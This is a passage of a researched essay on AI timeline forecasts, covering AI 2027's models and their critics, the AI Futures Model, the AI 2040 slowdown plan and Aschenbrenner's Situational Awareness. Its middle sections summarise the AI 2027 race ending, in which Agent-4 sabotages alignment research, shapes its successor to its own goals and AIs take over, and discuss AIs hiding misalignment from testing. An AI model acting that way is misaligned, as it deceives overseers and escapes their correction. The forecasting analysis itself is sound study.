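These are medians with wide ranges. Lifland's estimate for working without tests runs from less than a month to almost four years. Adding his total to 2026 gives 2029 or 2030. The simulation gave an earlier date, December 2028, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research along the way.

Three forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed estimates to the project, used the same method and gave a median of 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027. They were especially worried that AI agents might do much worse at work without automatic feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about 3.4 times. The forecasters also expected that real projects would require AI to keep track of what dozens of people want, often without anyone writing it down.

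FutureSearch moved its median one year later, to 2033, to allow for events outside the model. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, its account of the disagreement, lists possible government intervention, a crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and stumbles at the leading companies, which might also have priorities other than building a superhuman coder. The 2033 forecast appeared in the same document as the 2027 dates but attracted far less attention. In October 2025 FutureSearch (2025) reviewed the forecast after six months and quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who saw "some over-prediction going on in the industry".

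People may also be bad at listing gaps. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027*, a forum discussion, argued that this way of forecasting AI has a poor record, because researchers keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks were much further from real programming, so solving them left more to do. The forecast did allow time for unlisted gaps, five and a half months in Lifland's estimate and almost fifteen in FutureSearch's.

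### What the critics found

The first corrections came in May 2025. Lifland credited Peter Johnson, an outside critic, with suggesting or inspiring all of them. Lifland and Jurkovic list how each one affected Lifland's medians.

| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Account properly for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Make superexponential growth likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
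| Add uncertainty about how much progress comes from algorithms | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raise that share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Use a new forecast of research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| Use a new forecast of computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Let the 10% quickening vary | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| **New median for a superhuman coder** | **February 2029** | **March 2030** |

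Together, the effects moved Lifland's medians about 18 months later with the first method and 15 months later with the second. The separate effects don't add up exactly to these totals because each comes from its own batch of simulations.

Accounting for diminishing returns changed the dates most. The original simulation assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, algorithms would improve twice as fast for as long as the researchers stayed that productive. But researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, a laboratory with a fixed staff might have done ten years of research and need to double its total research for each equal step of progress. The next step would take ten years without AI, or five with AI that doubled everyone's productivity. The step after that would require twenty years' worth of research, which would take ten years even at double speed. With a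 constant speed-up, each step therefore takes less time than it would without AI, but progress still slows down.

In June a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal published a much harsher review, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Its main objection was to the superexponential curve, which becomes infinite on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% rate. Even if an AI started with a horizon of one nanosecond and needed to reach a trillion years, the curve would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

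The authors had also fixed the rate at 10%, with no uncertainty. Lifland later acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the figure had simply seemed reasonable. With his ten-year requirement, a rate of 5% would have given 4.2 years and 15% would have given 2.3, before accounting for any research speed-up.

titotal didn't find the reasons for the curve convincing either. A 10% reduction per doubling implies that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks is about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, since an amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job while a year-long job takes years of experience, and AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another of the authors' arguments was backwards. They had said that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and that allowing for this would make growth look more superexponential.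 titotal pointed out that quicker releases squeeze the dates on the chart together and so make recent progress look faster than it was.

The authors accepted that last point and withdrew the argument. They also apologised for tweeting a graph that wasn't typical of the simulation's runs, and agreed that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench. On the nanosecond test, Lifland replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon that much should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the arguments for such growth are stronger at long horizons. The May version already made that chance rise with the horizon, which resolves the problem the test raised, but the original simulation had no such rule and its users couldn't have guessed it.

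The authors rejected titotal's broader demand that a model have strong theoretical or empirical support before anyone uses it to make decisions. They thought their model was the least bad one available, and in December they added a disclaimer saying that it relied heavily on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to do otherwise. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traced much of the dispute to how closely a model should fit past data, and argued that titotal was too strict in several places. titotal had the stronger argument about presentation, at least, because the website showed precise-looking probability curves that a reader could easily have taken for something firmer than two people's guesses.

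Letting the 10% vary moved Lifland's medians by only about a month, while the correction for diminishing returns moved one of them by more than a year. In December 2025 the authors found another error of the same kind. Their code was supposed to raise the research speed-up gradually from 1.1x to 8.5x. It should have reached 1.87x at the halfway point but reached 3.06x, which put the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

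### The December 2025 model

That month the AI Futures Project replaced the whole simulation with the AI Futures Model, which divides the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. In the second, it acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

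Lifland told AXRP that the new model relates time horizons to effective compute, rather than extending METR's curve by date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by improvements in algorithms and data. Companies can't keep multiplying their chips and research staff at the present rate into the 2030s, so the horizon would grow more slowly then, unless AI took over enough of the research to compensate.

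Whether the last stage turns into an explosion depends on two numbers. The first is how much research effort increases when software becomes ten times as efficient, because more efficient software also means AI with better research taste. The second is how much more accumulated research the next tenfold gain requires. If research effort becomes 20 times as great and the next gain takes ten times as much research as the last one, that gain arrives in half the time. If effort grows only fivefold, the gain takes twice as long, and progress slows down. Neither number is well known. The forecasters estimate the first partly by asking people at AI companies how much better their best researchers are than average ones, and the second from the history of AI progress since the early 2010s.

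The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Lifland told AXRP that much of this delay came from correcting how the old model handled diminishing returns, which reduced the predicted research speed-up before that point. The new model also no longer equates faster coding with faster research. Even if programmers could write any experiment instantly, they would still have to decide which experiments were worth running and wait for chips to run them on.

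Lifland had meanwhile raised his probability that growth would be superexponential from 45% to 90%. That change alone would have brought the date closer, but the smaller speed-up outweighed it. December's delay was therefore largely a correction to the calculation rather than a response to AI progress that autumn.

The choice of a required horizon was still arbitrary. For an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo chose three years at 80% success and Lifland chose 125 years. Lifland's figure is over 12 times his April requirement for a superhuman coder, even though that is the stronger milestone. A reader pointed out that METR gives AI agents fairly basic software tools, and that with better ones a model might automate coding at a shorter horizon. AI Futures Project replied that it would be fair to lower the requirement a little for this reason, but that the effect hadn't seemed large enough to include.

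### April 2026: new data and changed judgement

In April 2026 the forecasters at AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier again. This time they kept much the same model and changed its inputs. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his required horizon from three years to one, while Lifland returned to the 4.5-month doubling time he had assumed a year before.

A rough calculation shows how far each of Kokotajlo's changes moved the forecast date. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and assumes a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours in a year.

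| Doubling time | Time to a three-year horizon | Time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 months | 59 months |
| 4 months | 49 months | 43 months |

These times are much longer than those in Kokotajlo's own forecast, which includes superexponential growth and faster research, so only the differences among these times matter here. Together, the two changes shorten the time by 25 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months and the lower requirement for six to nine, depending on which change is applied first.

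The shorter doubling time came mostly from new data, since the latest models continued the rapid growth seen since 2024. But METR's new set of tasks had also changed the scores of older models, and the forecasters had reexamined results they already had.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement based on his judgement of Opus 4.6. He may well be right, but no measurement establishes what the requirement is. Opus 4.6 had also already moved his date by raising the trend in METR's data, so it affected his forecast twice. Lifland reported no change to his requirement, yet his date for the Automated Coder still moved earlier by more than a year and a half, so the shift to earlier dates didn't depend on Kokotajlo's change of mind.

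### From 2x to 20x

By August, AI Futures Project wanted a method that didn't need a required horizon, so it turned to coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the method tracks the part above 1x and assumes it doubles at a regular interval. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that uplift was 2x at the time, that the part above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x.

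- At 2x, uplift minus 1 is 1. At 20x, it is 19.
- Growing 19-fold takes log₂ 19 doublings, or about 4.25.
- At five months each, that is about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The table below shows how the date changes with the assumptions. Its top row uses the doubling time the group estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and its right-hand column uses the 32x from the group's full model. The other new values are only for comparison.

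| Doubling time | 10x is enough | 20x is enough | 32x is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

The choice of threshold affects the forecast date less in this method than in the one based on time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 10x to 32x adds only nine months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. This is the method's main advantage, because forecasters' estimates of the required uplift differ by a factor of a few, while their estimates of the required time horizon differ by a factor of 40 or more.

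The starting point is a bigger problem, because the method is most sensitive to it and METR has had so much trouble measuring it. METR's estimate was 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this too low. Starting from 1.2x in August 2026 gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04x gives spring 2030. These dates are about a year apart, even though both figures mean that AI barely helps. At 4x, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026, the date would be September 2027.

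The five-month doubling time is uncertain too. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually large jump in capability. It argued that employees probably exaggerate, but that this would distort the growth rate only if they had begun to exaggerate more. However, the two uplift figures aren't directly comparable, because 1.25x was the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and 4x was a geometric mean of survey answers. Kokotajlo prudently settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt's intuition that growth was slower.

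One commenter raised a more basic objection, that coding uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, whereas an Automated Coder has to work without people. If AI did 99% of the coding but humans still had to do the last 1%, programmers would be enormously productive and no company would fire them all. The full model is meant to address this by assuming that AI eventually masters every coding task, and it calculates when that happens from the current growth in uplift. The assumption is sensible for the long run, but it is harder to know whether AI will master the last few tasks soon after the others. Halstead suggested that poor judgement and misaligned behaviour might hold AI back on those tasks even while its technical skills kept improving.

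### Revenue and the pace of the scenario

The group also tried to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive from the leading AI company's revenue. They reasoned that customers will pay far more for AI that can do most of a programmer's job, so revenue indirectly measures how useful AI has become. Annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly a year's progress. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, and assumed revenue would multiply by five to seven each year. At those rates, the next tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

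Revenue is easier to check than uplift because companies report it, but it depends on much besides capability. A company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its chips or by charging more for the same service. No one knows how much an AI company would be earning when it first no longer needed programmers. The forecasters gave the most weight to uplift.

Kokotajlo also compared the pace of real progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario begins in the spring of 2025 and reaches full coding automation around the start of 2027, after 1.75 years. If real progress is 75% as fast, reaching that point takes 1.75 / 0.75, or 2.33 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. In April 2026 the group estimated the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August its estimate was 70–90%, depending on which predictions it counted and how it averaged them.

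| Pace compared with the scenario | Full coding automation |
|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

AI progress may have sped up less than the rise from 65% suggests. Between the two assessments, the group dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look slower.

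The percentage covers only predictions the group could express as numbers. Among the other predictions, the scenario was about right that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind. It was wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a national priority, and probably wrong about how secure the leading American companies would be. The biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

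### How independent the methods are

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation's results before he chose his inputs for the full model. The group admitted that its members might have unknowingly steered towards their existing views.

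Even without any steering, the three methods have a lot in common. All of them use the AI Futures Model, with the same forecasts of chips, researchers and algorithms, so if computing power grows more slowly than the group expects, all three dates will be too early. Two of the methods also depend heavily on Anthropic, whose staff supplied the uplift surveys and whose sales have driven much of the revenue growth. The comparison with *AI 2027* is somewhat more independent, because *AI 2027* made its predictions in advance. But the comparison includes the group's own estimates of uplift, and it assumes that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, whose own pace was a guess.

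The dates may depend more on who makes the estimates than on the method. In August 2026 three different methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date when he supplied the inputs. Lifland and FutureSearch had used the same method in April 2025 and got dates four years apart.

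## AI 2027: what happened to the authors' estimate of catastrophe

The timeline of *AI 2027* roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The simulations came later, mainly to explain the team's reasoning, and the team built nothing similar for the chance of catastrophe. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs in the story are misaligned probably because most of the team expected that from the start, and he described himself as "generally confused" about how likely alignment is to succeed. When the team corrected its simulations, its forecast dates changed, but it had no calculated risk of catastrophe to update. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* noted that the later dates came without a new prediction of whether or when AI might destroy humanity.

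### One vote, two endings

Both endings share the same story until late 2027. By then China has stolen a model from OpenBrain and is only a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff have found evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research, and someone has resigned and leaked the evidence to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to continue at full speed.

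In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. AIs spread through the company and the government, then direct an enormous build-up of robots and factories. America and China agree to run a shared AI meant to respect both countries' aims, without realising that the AIs on both sides are misaligned. The AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, but Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027. The AIs use the years in between to make sure they can survive without people.

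In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes for a delay and OpenBrain switches to a safer design. The two countries still make a deal, but this time only China's AI is misaligned. Humanity survives, though very few people may hold great power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. They intended both endings as forecasts, not recommendations. The AXRP host twice said that the team considered the race ending more likely, and Lifland didn't dispute it. Lifland said that even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain could not have been very confident that things would go well. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, called the race ending the only realistic path and said the slowdown ending contained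 "wildly optimistic miracles".

### How the race is lost

The bad ending depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. In Inference Magazine's summary of *AI 2027*, human researchers have stopped contributing by June 2027, and by September AI does all the research, about 50 times as fast as people did before. At that speed, if a safety team spends a month investigating a warning sign, the technology advances in that month as far as it once did in four years.

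It also depends on a misaligned AI building the next one. Agent-4 can do this without escaping from OpenBrain, and by staying it can shape the company's research and later advise the government. If it escaped, it could seize few chips without anyone noticing, and the AIs still inside the leading companies would soon overtake it. The AXRP host objected that if humans find it hard to align a more capable AI, Agent-4 should find it hard too. Lifland partly agreed, and in the story Agent-4 slows its work on capabilities to gain time. But he guessed that it could put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers. He also suggested that an AI might find it easier to pass on its existing goals than humans would to instil different ones.

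The committee votes to continue partly because China is so close behind. With a lead of several years, OpenBrain could stop and investigate without being overtaken. Lifland now expects the American companies to be close to each other too, which could increase the pressure to race. But it might also make it harder for a single company to take power, so he doesn't think a closer race is simply worse.

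### Takeover without extinction

People often use "doom" for three different outcomes: loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct the AIs or shut them down; takeover, in which the AIs hold the decisive power; and extinction, in which everyone dies. In the race ending of AI 2027, humanity loses control in 2027, the AIs effectively run everything by 2030, and extinction follows. But AIs might also take over and leave people alive.

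Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He mainly argues that a superintelligence with the whole planet's resources could move people somewhere like Antarctica with only a small delay to its plans. If it cared about humans even slightly, that might be enough for it to spare them. He also mentions acausal trade, a speculative idea in which the AI would spare humans as its side of an unspoken bargain with distant aliens who care about them. But the AI might still kill people if it considered them a nuisance or a small risk.

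This estimate assumes that a misaligned AI is in a position to kill everyone, so the overall chance of extinction by this route also depends on how likely that is. If takeover had a 70% chance and extinction followed half the time, the chance of extinction would be 35%.

### Where the 70% comes from

| Forecaster | When | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", undefined |
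| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | Advanced AI destroys or severely harms humanity |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | 70% | A very large catastrophe in which AI takes control |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | More likely than not | Loss of control under current conditions |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | About 15% | Total catastrophe, if the world adopts his group's plan for a slowdown |
| Lifland | March 2023 | 35% | AI catastrophe, loosely defined |
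| Lifland | Early 2026 | Below 50% | Misaligned AI kills everyone, if it is in a position to |
| Alexander | March 2023 | About 33% | AI kills humanity |

Kokotajlo's estimate dates back to at least 2023, when he wrote that "AI doom is 70% likely" and that anyone who put it below about 20% was being very unreasonable. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him in a list of estimates for extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", but that is the list's description, and the quotation doesn't define doom.

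The number reached a wider audience in June 2024 through news coverage of an open letter Kokotajlo had helped organise. The New York Post (2024), citing *The New York Times*, gave it as the probability that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity, which covers much more than extinction.

Kokotajlo repeated the 70% estimate in July 2026 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, and the producers put it in the episode's title. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, reports that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that he corrected himself during the interview to say extinction was only one possibility within it. Hamamoto works for a Japanese company that sells AI services and wrote the article from a transcript with AI assistance, so his account is weaker evidence than the recording, but it fits the 2024 wording well.

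In August Kokotajlo said that loss of control was more likely than not under current conditions. His statement fits any probability above 50%, so it isn't evidence that he had lowered his estimate.

His median date for AGI was 2027 when he gave the first two figures and about 2029 when he repeated the number in 2026, so a delay of about two years made no visible difference to his estimate of catastrophe. But he gave none of these figures in the winter of 2025–26, when his dates were at their latest, so they can't show whether his estimate dipped then. The description of the event also changed, and his estimate could easily have shifted by a few percentage points without changing such a round number.

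There is less evidence of the other authors' estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander put his own at about 33% and thought it more likely that humanity would survive, at least for a while. He listed Lifland at 35%, and at the time Lifland still expected AGI around the 2040s. Lifland's later figure of below 50% is the chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over, so it doesn't replace the 35%. If he still gave extinction 35%, he would have to put the chance of a takeover above 70%.

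### A slower takeoff

The authors did change their estimate of how long takeoff would last. When they published the scenario, they called its pace through 2027 roughly their median guess and thought takeoff could plausibly go five times faster or slower. In early 2026 Lifland told AXRP that his median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a 20% chance of ten years or more. In August the group also changed its model in a way that made the predicted takeoff slower.

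The long tail of Lifland's forecast makes the change look larger than it is. A lognormal curve, a common choice for durations that may run very long, gives about a 36% chance of a takeoff in under a year when fitted to both of his numbers. The pace in *AI 2027* is therefore faster than his median but still quite likely.

By the scenario's logic, a two-year takeoff should be safer than a one-year takeoff, since researchers would have twice as long to investigate each warning and governments would have longer to respond. Lifland says slower takeoffs feel less pressing because people can do something about them later. But a rival three months behind would be closer in capability than in a faster takeoff, which would make a pause harder to justify. Lifland hasn't said how much the longer takeoff changes his estimate of the risk.

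### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives a better idea of what the group's members think would reduce the risk. It recommends how governments should handle superintelligence. Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

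The plan has four parts.

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid the rapid loop in which AI automates AI research, so progress continues at something closer to its historical pace. Companies reach AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then pause.
- **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though their customers' conversations stay private.
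- **Spread the technology.** Several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so nobody gains an overwhelming lead.
- **Keep it reversible.** Each side can disable or destroy data centres built after the deal if the other breaks it. America might put new ones in Mongolia and China might put them in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

The authors think inspectors could verify such a deal because about 99% of the chips that matter for AI are in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the initial verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Even with the deal, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036–37, and the economy grows so quickly that governments limit its growth to one doubling a year.

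Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). He was describing a longer takeoff rather than a later start to the same one.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with the plan in place, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. According to Hamamoto's report on the July podcast, Kokotajlo doesn't expect it to happen.

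These figures suggest that much of Kokotajlo's 70% comes from pessimism about what governments and companies will do. If the 70% and the 15% refer to the same event, and the plan has a 10% chance, his estimate without the plan would have to be about 76%. Raising the plan's chance to 20% would then lower the overall risk by about six percentage points. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a disaster from people who think it can but won't. Kokotajlo mostly belongs in the second group.

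The extra decade explains only part of the difference between 76% and 15%. The plan also brings openness, inspections and an end to the race, and a world in which the United States and China had agreed on all this would probably handle AI better in other ways too.

### Two years later, or ten years slower

Kokotajlo moved his dates about two years later without visibly changing his risk estimate, yet he thinks a ten-year delay by agreement would greatly reduce the risk. These positions are compatible because the delays come at different points.

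| | Forecast moves two years later | Governments agree to a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI available during the extra time | Too weak to automate research | Eventually as good as top human experts |
| Length of takeoff | May still be about a year | About a decade |
| Rivals | Still months behind and racing | Under the same rules and inspections |
| If alignment remains unsolved | Stopping means losing the lead | The pause can continue indefinitely |

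Similarly, the calendar year isn't an input to a simple model that Lifland sketched for the new scenario. The chance of successful alignment depends on how much computing power a company uses for it, compared with what it would use to race ahead on capabilities, and on how well the people in charge make decisions. A later date helps only if it leads companies to put more computing power into alignment or make better decisions, and a treaty could lead them to do both.

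Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough for alignment. A capable AI that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing could miss the most dangerous failures. Developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and some of those stops might mean abandoning a design and training a new one. Safer methods may also take longer. He admits that nobody knows how long alignment will take, and part of his argument is that difficult problems are rarely solved in three months. That is a good reason not to expect alignment within three months, but it is little help in estimating whether it would take two years or twenty.

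He is also unsure whether ten years would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. The plan depends on first building honest, cooperative AIs at the level of human experts, then having vast numbers of them work on alignment at perhaps a hundred times human speed. But his warning about hidden failures applies to these AIs too. If researchers can't tell an honest assistant from one that is pretending, they could spend the decade relying on dishonest help. Under the plan, separately trained AIs would monitor one another, and researchers would try to read the models' internal workings. These measures might work, and ten years would give people a far better chance to find out than three months would. The most valuable protection is probably that governments can extend the pause.

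One critic of the plan argued that openly published research might eventually lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on large data centres wouldn't prevent. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project announcement thought politicians who took superintelligence seriously enough to sign such a deal would simply take over the AI companies, and said the scenario left this possibility out.

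A later forecast matters more than it seems to, both because people could use the extra years for safety work and because it is some evidence of a slower and safer takeoff. Lifland thinks the date and the speed of takeoff are strongly correlated. If automated coding takes longer than expected, AI progress probably requires more computing power and better algorithms than he assumed, so the remaining steps to superintelligence should take longer too.

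A delay could also increase the danger, because companies keep buying chips while they wait, and more chips make research faster once AI can do it. Kokotajlo worries about this in his own plan. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race might resume with ten or a hundred times the computing power and go faster than before, so he wants each side to be able to destroy the new data centres. There is no such safeguard if AI arrives later than first forecast, although the number of chips would grow less over two years, and Lifland expects that growth to slow in the 2030s. Neither man has published an estimate of the net effect, so a constant 70% is defensible, but it doesn't follow from their argument.

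Dates also affect whether anyone can carry out the plan in time. In the scenario, an American president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029. By November 2026, all six of the group's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. If they are right, the president would decide at least several months too late to prevent the automation of AI research, and governments would have to negotiate during the takeoff or act much sooner than they do in the scenario.

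## Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner used a simpler method than Kokotajlo, extending a few trend lines, and arrived at much the same date. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. According to Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev*, OpenAI accused him of leaking confidential information, while he says it fired him for warning about Chinese espionage, which OpenAI denies. That June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness*. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, so he now has a financial stake in what investors believe about AI.

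### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) advised anyone who kept being surprised by AI to "just start counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. He counted growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the largest models, and in algorithmic efficiency, which lets a company get the same result from less calculation. In a talk that September, he said each was growing by about half an OOM a year (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). Effective compute is the product of the two, so their OOMs add.

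| | Each year | 2023 to 2027 at that rate | His range for 2023 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOM (3.2x) | 2 OOM (100x) | 2–3 OOM |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOM (3.2x) | 2 OOM (100x) | 1–3 OOM |
| Effective compute | 1 OOM (10x) | 4 OOM (10,000x) | 3–6 OOM |

He called the third source of progress "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. The chatbots of early 2024 could do little reasoning before answering, and they kept no memory of a conversation once it ended. *From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicts fixes that include long-term memory, better use of software tools and more test-time compute, which lets a model work on a problem for longer before answering. With enough of these, he thought, a chatbot would become an agent that a company could take on like a new remote employee.

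To turn orders of magnitude of effective compute into a date, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to roughly a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler. He projected another jump of that size by 2027, which would produce something like an expert.

This is the weakest step, because there is no way to convert OOMs into years of schooling. The two jumps aren't quite the same size either. By his count, GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6 OOMs, or between 30,000 and a million times the effective compute, while his yearly rates add up to only four OOMs, or 10,000 times, by 2027. He made up most of the difference by expecting companies to build faster than the trend, which brought his best guess to about five OOMs. He also admitted that companies might run short of text to train on, and that getting past this would take new algorithms.

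Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is not a median forecast. He argued that effective compute was growing unusually fast because companies were making a one-time increase in spending, from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions. After about 2030, each further order of magnitude would take longer. He wrote that someone who thought AGI was hard could therefore have a much later median but should still put the most likely year in the late 2020s.

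### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expected companies to use their first AGIs to do AI research. He thought they would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies, which could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, that decade of progress would amount to five orders of magnitude, about the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

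Aschenbrenner thought a million times more researchers could plausibly make progress ten times faster, even after allowing for scarce chips and diminishing returns. In his timetable, the intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. The takeoff lasts about a year, as in *AI 2027*, but he estimated its length with a rough division instead of a simulation.

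### The forecasts against the record

| Claim in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters grow about tenfold every two years | Public data fitted this up to mid-2025 | On track |
| Algorithms become 3.2 times as efficient each year | Similar up to mid-2025, with little public data since | Not measurable now |
| Agents work like remote colleagues by 2027 | Week-long tasks in tests, much shorter ones in real research | On track in tests, unproven at work |
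| A company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October | Behind |
| AI automates AI research around 2027 | AI appears to speed up research but hasn't taken it over | On track, not yet due |
| Open models fade | They remain competitive | Wrong |

He expected the largest clusters to grow from the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for GPT-4 in 2022, to 100 million in 2030. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with Patel from the day the essays came out, he described this "trillion-dollar cluster" as "just the continuation of straight lines on a graph". He had tentatively projected 100,000 chips for 2024, and xAI announced a cluster of that size in September of that year. One reader later checked his growth figures against public data up to June 2025 and found them mostly right. But a company may not use its whole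 cluster for one model. A commenter on that review pointed out that Meta had trained Llama 4 on only 32,000 H100s, after talk of more than 100,000.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to check because the leading companies no longer publish their best methods. Researchers often announce large efficiency gains from methods that few companies adopt. Aschenbrenner now believes algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. He bases this partly on METR's report on Anthropic, but the scores in that report measure the models' capability, which also rises with more chips.

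For agents, Aschenbrenner drew up a scale of how long a model could usefully think. *Tracking AI Progress*, an anonymous web page that follows his predictions, reproduces the scale. A few thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) correspond to half an hour of his own work, 100,000 to a working week, and millions to several months. GPT-6 Astra has reached the working week in METR's tests, but OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of real research tasks lasting a few hours. That is too unreliable for a remote colleague, so much remains to be done by the end of 2027.

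In *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris called revenue the clearest miss, since the best figure that March was $60 billion a year. A reply objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with three months left, wasn't bad. Aschenbrenner's mistake was his starting point. He had assumed that a company would reach $10 billion early in 2025 and then double its revenue every six months. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026) puts Anthropic at only $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $81 billion in October 2026, a doubling about every three and a half months. Even when growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, revenue was on pace to double in under six months.

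Harris had Claude do most of the checking, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is partly AI-written, so both are less independent than a human audit would be. The scorecard rates three of the main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rates as wrong is that open models would fade, although commenters disputed this.

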